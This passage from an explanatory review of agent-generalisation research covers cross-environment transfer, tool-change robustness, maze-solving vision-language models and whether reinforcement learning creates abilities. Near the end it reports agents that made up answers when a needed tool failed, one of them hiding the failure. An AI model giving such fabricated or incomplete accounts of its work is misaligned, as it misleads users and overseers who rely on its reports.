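| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 |
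| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 |

Across both model sizes, 28 of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments rose, and the average change across all 40 was a gain of a little over three points. This gain is small compared with the improvement within an environment. When the larger model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose by 60.1 points.

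Xi and colleagues explain some of the larger changes by the agents' behavior. Before training, the model tended to paste a whole shopping request into WebShop's search bar. Training on SearchQA taught it to search for the key details, and its WebShop score rose by 18.5 points. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, and the researchers argue that agents trained there come to depend on the list. That would explain why the WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training on BabyAI.

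A sense of space should matter most in BabyAI, the grid world, and ALFWorld, the household, so transfer between them is a rough test of whether a spatial concept carried over. In the larger model, ALFWorld training raised the BabyAI score by 5.9 points, less than training on web searches (13.3), shopping (12.2) or crafting (11.0). Searching the web doesn't teach an agent to navigate a grid, so the BabyAI gains probably came from something more general, such as writing valid actions or staying on task. In the other direction, BabyAI training raised the larger model's ALFWorld score by 1.6 points and cut the smaller model's from 13.2 to 4.5.

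It is not clear why scores in other environments mostly rose in this experiment and mostly fell in the Llama experiment. The models and most of the environments differ, but the starting points may matter more. Xi and colleagues began with an ordinary Qwen chat model, which could still learn general habits of acting in any environment. The warmed-up Llama model had already practised in three of its four environments, so it had fewer of these habits left to learn and more existing skill to lose. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could repeat the experiment after giving Qwen the same warm-up.

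### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained agents in one environment after another. An agent usually kept what it had learned in the first environment while it trained in the second, in contrast to the losses in untrained environments. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, for example, the larger model scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly better than an agent trained only there, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3.

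Training in a second environment did not reliably improve performance in the remaining three. Agents that started in WebShop improved further in TextCraft after training in any other environment. But adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0, so the more varied training did not prevent the harm from BabyAI's list of actions. Agents trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than agents trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that the better order goes from easy to hard, since BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives little.

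Training in all five environments, either one after another or mixed together, produced a single agent that did well in all of them. This is useful in practice, but it left no unseen environment for testing the agent. A network could reach those scores by learning a separate set of habits for each environment. To find out whether variety itself helps, researchers would have to hold out one environment and use it to compare agents trained for the same total time in one, two and four of the others.

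### More environments, or the right variations

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that researchers should greatly increase the number of environments. They define an environment as a set of executable rules that determine the available actions, their effects, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A new goal under the same rules is only a new task. By this standard, the first XLand agents mostly received new tasks, while AdA trained in new environments because the production rules changed.

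Their argument is that training in one environment $E_0$ maximises the agent's average return there, $V(E_0)$, when what matters for a general agent is its return over a whole distribution of environments. They measure the mismatch as

$$\Delta_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[\,\lvert V(E) - V(E_0)\rvert\,\right]$$

For Xi and colleagues' WebShop agent, the gap between its score in WebShop and its scores in the other four environments averages about 42 points. But this gap could reflect differences in difficulty between environments as well as poor transfer. Before any training, the same model scored 40 points higher in BabyAI than in ALFWorld.

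Their test of whether two environments really differ has a related problem. They count two environments as different if some way of acting would produce different records of observations, actions and feedback. Repainting every wall would meet this test, though it might not require any new skill. A generator could therefore produce thousands of environments that pass the test but teach an agent almost nothing.

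Zhang and colleagues consider several objections, including that a few carefully built environments may be more useful than many generated ones, and that an agent that will always work under the same rules may only need more tasks. They largely accept both points and limit their claim to agents that must adapt when the rules change. They argue for this claim but do not train agents to test it.

An experiment by Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) shows how badly agents can cope with such changes. They trained two Qwen2.5-7B agents to answer questions about places in Beijing, one by supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked examples) and the other by reinforcement learning. The agents had 12 tools for looking up phone numbers and coordinates, measuring distances and calculating ticket prices. Under the original rules, the fine-tuned agent answered about 82 per cent of questions correctly and the reinforcement-learning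 agent about 91 per cent.

The researchers then changed one tool at a time. When they replaced its name with a meaningless code and left its description intact, average accuracy fell to about 65 per cent for the agent trained by imitation and 86 per cent for the one trained by reinforcement learning. When they kept the familiar name but changed the description to forbid the tool's use, accuracy fell to about 50 and 69 per cent respectively. The reinforcement-learning agent evidently relied more on the descriptions, though it was still fragile.

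Both agents did badly when the tools' inputs and outputs were swapped. For example, a tool that turned a phone number into a name in training turned a name into a phone number in the test, so the agent had to arrange its steps differently. The new tool descriptions made the swap clear, but both agents often acted as if the old order still applied. Lv and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned a fixed sequence of actions rather than a structure they could reason about. The maze agent that may only have replayed a list of moves raises the same doubt, but it is stronger here because these agents were given descriptions of the change.

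The same researchers then added altered examples to the imitating agent's training. The table shows how far its accuracy was below normal in three difficult tests and how often it correctly refused an impossible task.

| Alterations in training | Familiar name, forbidden tool | Told to switch tools | Reversed inputs and outputs | Refused an impossible task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
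| Unexpected feedback | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| Impossible tasks | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| Reworded tool names and descriptions | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |
| All of these | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |

Each kind of alteration helped most on tests that resembled it. Practice with unexpected feedback nearly removed the problem with switching tools but did not help with reversed inputs and outputs. Some benefits carried over to other tests. For example, rewording the tools also helped when their functions were reversed, presumably because the agent had learned to read the descriptions. These results favour varied training, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, but suggest that the number of environments matters less than whether the variation includes the thing that will change. The CoinRun agents, for instance, benefited more from a few added levels with a moved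 coin than from 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place.

### Teaching a vision-language model to solve mazes

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so researchers can train it directly on spatial problems. Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, trained one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on pictures of mazes. The model receives an overhead view of the whole maze, with the start in green and the goal in red, and outputs a list of moves such as "up, up, left". Its answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference route exactly.

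They trained it with GRPO on 4,700 mazes whose routes had at most five moves and two turns. The untrained model almost never solved the longer ones, so rewarding only complete solutions would have given it nothing to learn from. They gave partial credit instead. A correct route of $n$ moves earns $0.2\,n$, and a wrong answer whose first $k$ moves are right earns $0.1\,k$, with a bonus in both cases for routes with turns. Without the bonus, a complete five-move route earns 1.0 and one that goes wrong after three moves earns 0.3. Eight failed attempts can therefore receive different rewards, which lets the model learn before it has ever succeeded.

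Before training, the model's success rate fell below 1 per cent once a route had more than two moves or more than one turn. After training, it still had some success at about six moves, slightly more than in any route it had trained on, but it failed completely at eight. It also solved about 10 per cent of mazes with two turns. The Sokoban planning agent had a similar limit. Its rule for extending a path also worked on larger boards, but only until the signal faded.

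Shen and colleagues then tested the model on real maps without further training. They report improvements on both MapBench, which tests route-finding on street maps, and ReasonMap, which tests it on transit networks. This is a harder test than new mazes would be, because a street map looks nothing like a maze. But the reward also covered the format of the answer and the reasoning, and a model that writes more orderly answers may do better on any map. A useful control would be to train the same model, with the same format rewards, on pictures that pose no spatial problem.

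### Did training create the ability?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows occasionally, unless small improvements lead it to something new. Some researchers therefore argue that it mostly elicits abilities the model already has. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and others, which found that a model without reinforcement learning can often match one with it on mathematics problems if it gets enough attempts. Shen and colleagues respond that mathematics is a special case because models see so much of it before reinforcement learning begins, and that mazes are a better place to look for new abilities.

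The usual test is to sample many answers from the base model, the one that has not yet had reinforcement learning, and count a problem as solved if any answer is right. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will almost always fail on a single try, but has a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 512 attempts. Reinforcement learning could therefore raise the model's single-try score by making a rare correct answer more common, without adding any ability. If the base model never succeeds, however many attempts it gets, it apparently has no correct answer for training to make more common.

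On routes of up to four moves, the base model's success rose with more attempts. On routes of five or more moves, or with two or more turns, it stayed at zero through 512 attempts and showed the same pattern at 1,024. The trained model solved more of the six- and seven-move mazes as its attempts increased. Shen and colleagues regard this as decisive evidence that training created new behaviour.

It is good evidence that the base model would not have produced these answers under the same conditions, but comparing it with random guessing complicates the picture. There are four possible moves, so there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible lists of five moves. Someone who knew the length and guessed at random would find the right list within 512 attempts in

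$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{512} \approx 39\%$$

of mazes. Even a guesser who also picked the length at random from one to ten would succeed in about 5 per cent. The base model did worse than both. Its attempts varied, according to the examples that Shen and colleagues show, but they must have shared some error that kept it away from the right answer. It may have misread the picture, for instance, or favoured certain shapes of route. Training could have removed such an error and released an ability to plan routes that was there all along.

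The results on real maps give some support to this reading. On MapBench, all the models had some success with routes of six or more steps, although the base model could not manage five moves in a maze. A step on a street map differs from a move in a maze, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the base model's limit in mazes was not a general limit on its spatial reasoning.

Repeated sampling has further weaknesses. Whether a model scores zero depends on the prompt and on how randomly it samples its answers, so a different prompt with a worked example might produce successes. A success can also be luck, which is more likely with more attempts and fewer possible answers. Luck is unlikely to explain the trained model's successes, though, because a random guess at a six-move route has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of being right.

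Most importantly, the method counts answers, so it cannot detect a concept that never affects them. The base model's activity might accurately encode where the walls are even though the paths it gives as answers pass through them. It would help to test a probe for the walls on the model before and after training, and on a copy with random weights. If the probe did equally well before and after, training had probably taught the model to use information about the walls that it already encoded. If the probe did no better on the base model than on the random copy but improved after training, training had created that information.

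### How a concept can be present and unused

A network can work something out without using it, because nothing in training prevents this. For example, a hypothetical navigation model sees a corridor and receives an instruction to turn left or right towards a doorway. Its activity encodes both the doorway's position and the instruction. In training the instructions are always correct, so the two always agree, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun, and a model that follows only the instruction finds every doorway. A probe can read the doorway's position from the model's activity without error, even though the model never uses it. Mirroring the picture while keeping the instruction would reveal this, because the model would turn towards a blank wall. A causal intervention would also reveal it, because changing the encoded position would not change the turn.

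The encoding of the doorway may be left over from pre-training on photographs, where it was useful for describing a scene. If the designers remove the instructions, reinforcement learning only has to link the turn to the position that the model already encodes. The model will then learn to use doorways very quickly, even though repeated sampling before this training would have shown no sign that it could. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined, but the model had the concept before reinforcement learning began.

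A network can also use a concept for one output and ignore it for another. In Crafter, the value function may reflect the rule about pickaxes and diamonds even if the policy does not. Lv and colleagues' language agents are another example. When a tool they needed failed and had no substitute, the agent trained by reinforcement learning typically wrote that the tool seemed to be unavailable, then made up an answer. The agent trained by imitation also made up an answer, but didn't mention the failure. Every training problem had a solution, and the reward was for correct answers in the right format, so training gave the agent no reason to stop. What an agent writes is only indirect evidence of what its network encodes, but the agent could hardly have reported the failure so regularly without detecting it. Reporting it made little difference to what the agent did next.

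The losses in Liu and colleagues' experiment may be of this kind too. When ALFWorld training without written reasoning reduced WebShop success to 1.0 per cent, the model may have lost its knowledge of the shop, or it may have kept that knowledge but learned to choose actions without using it. Brief retraining on WebShop could help distinguish these possibilities. The original Llama model needed 20 steps of WebShop training to go from almost zero to 34.4 per cent. If the ALFWorld agent returned to its old score in two or three steps, it had probably kept most of its knowledge of the shop.
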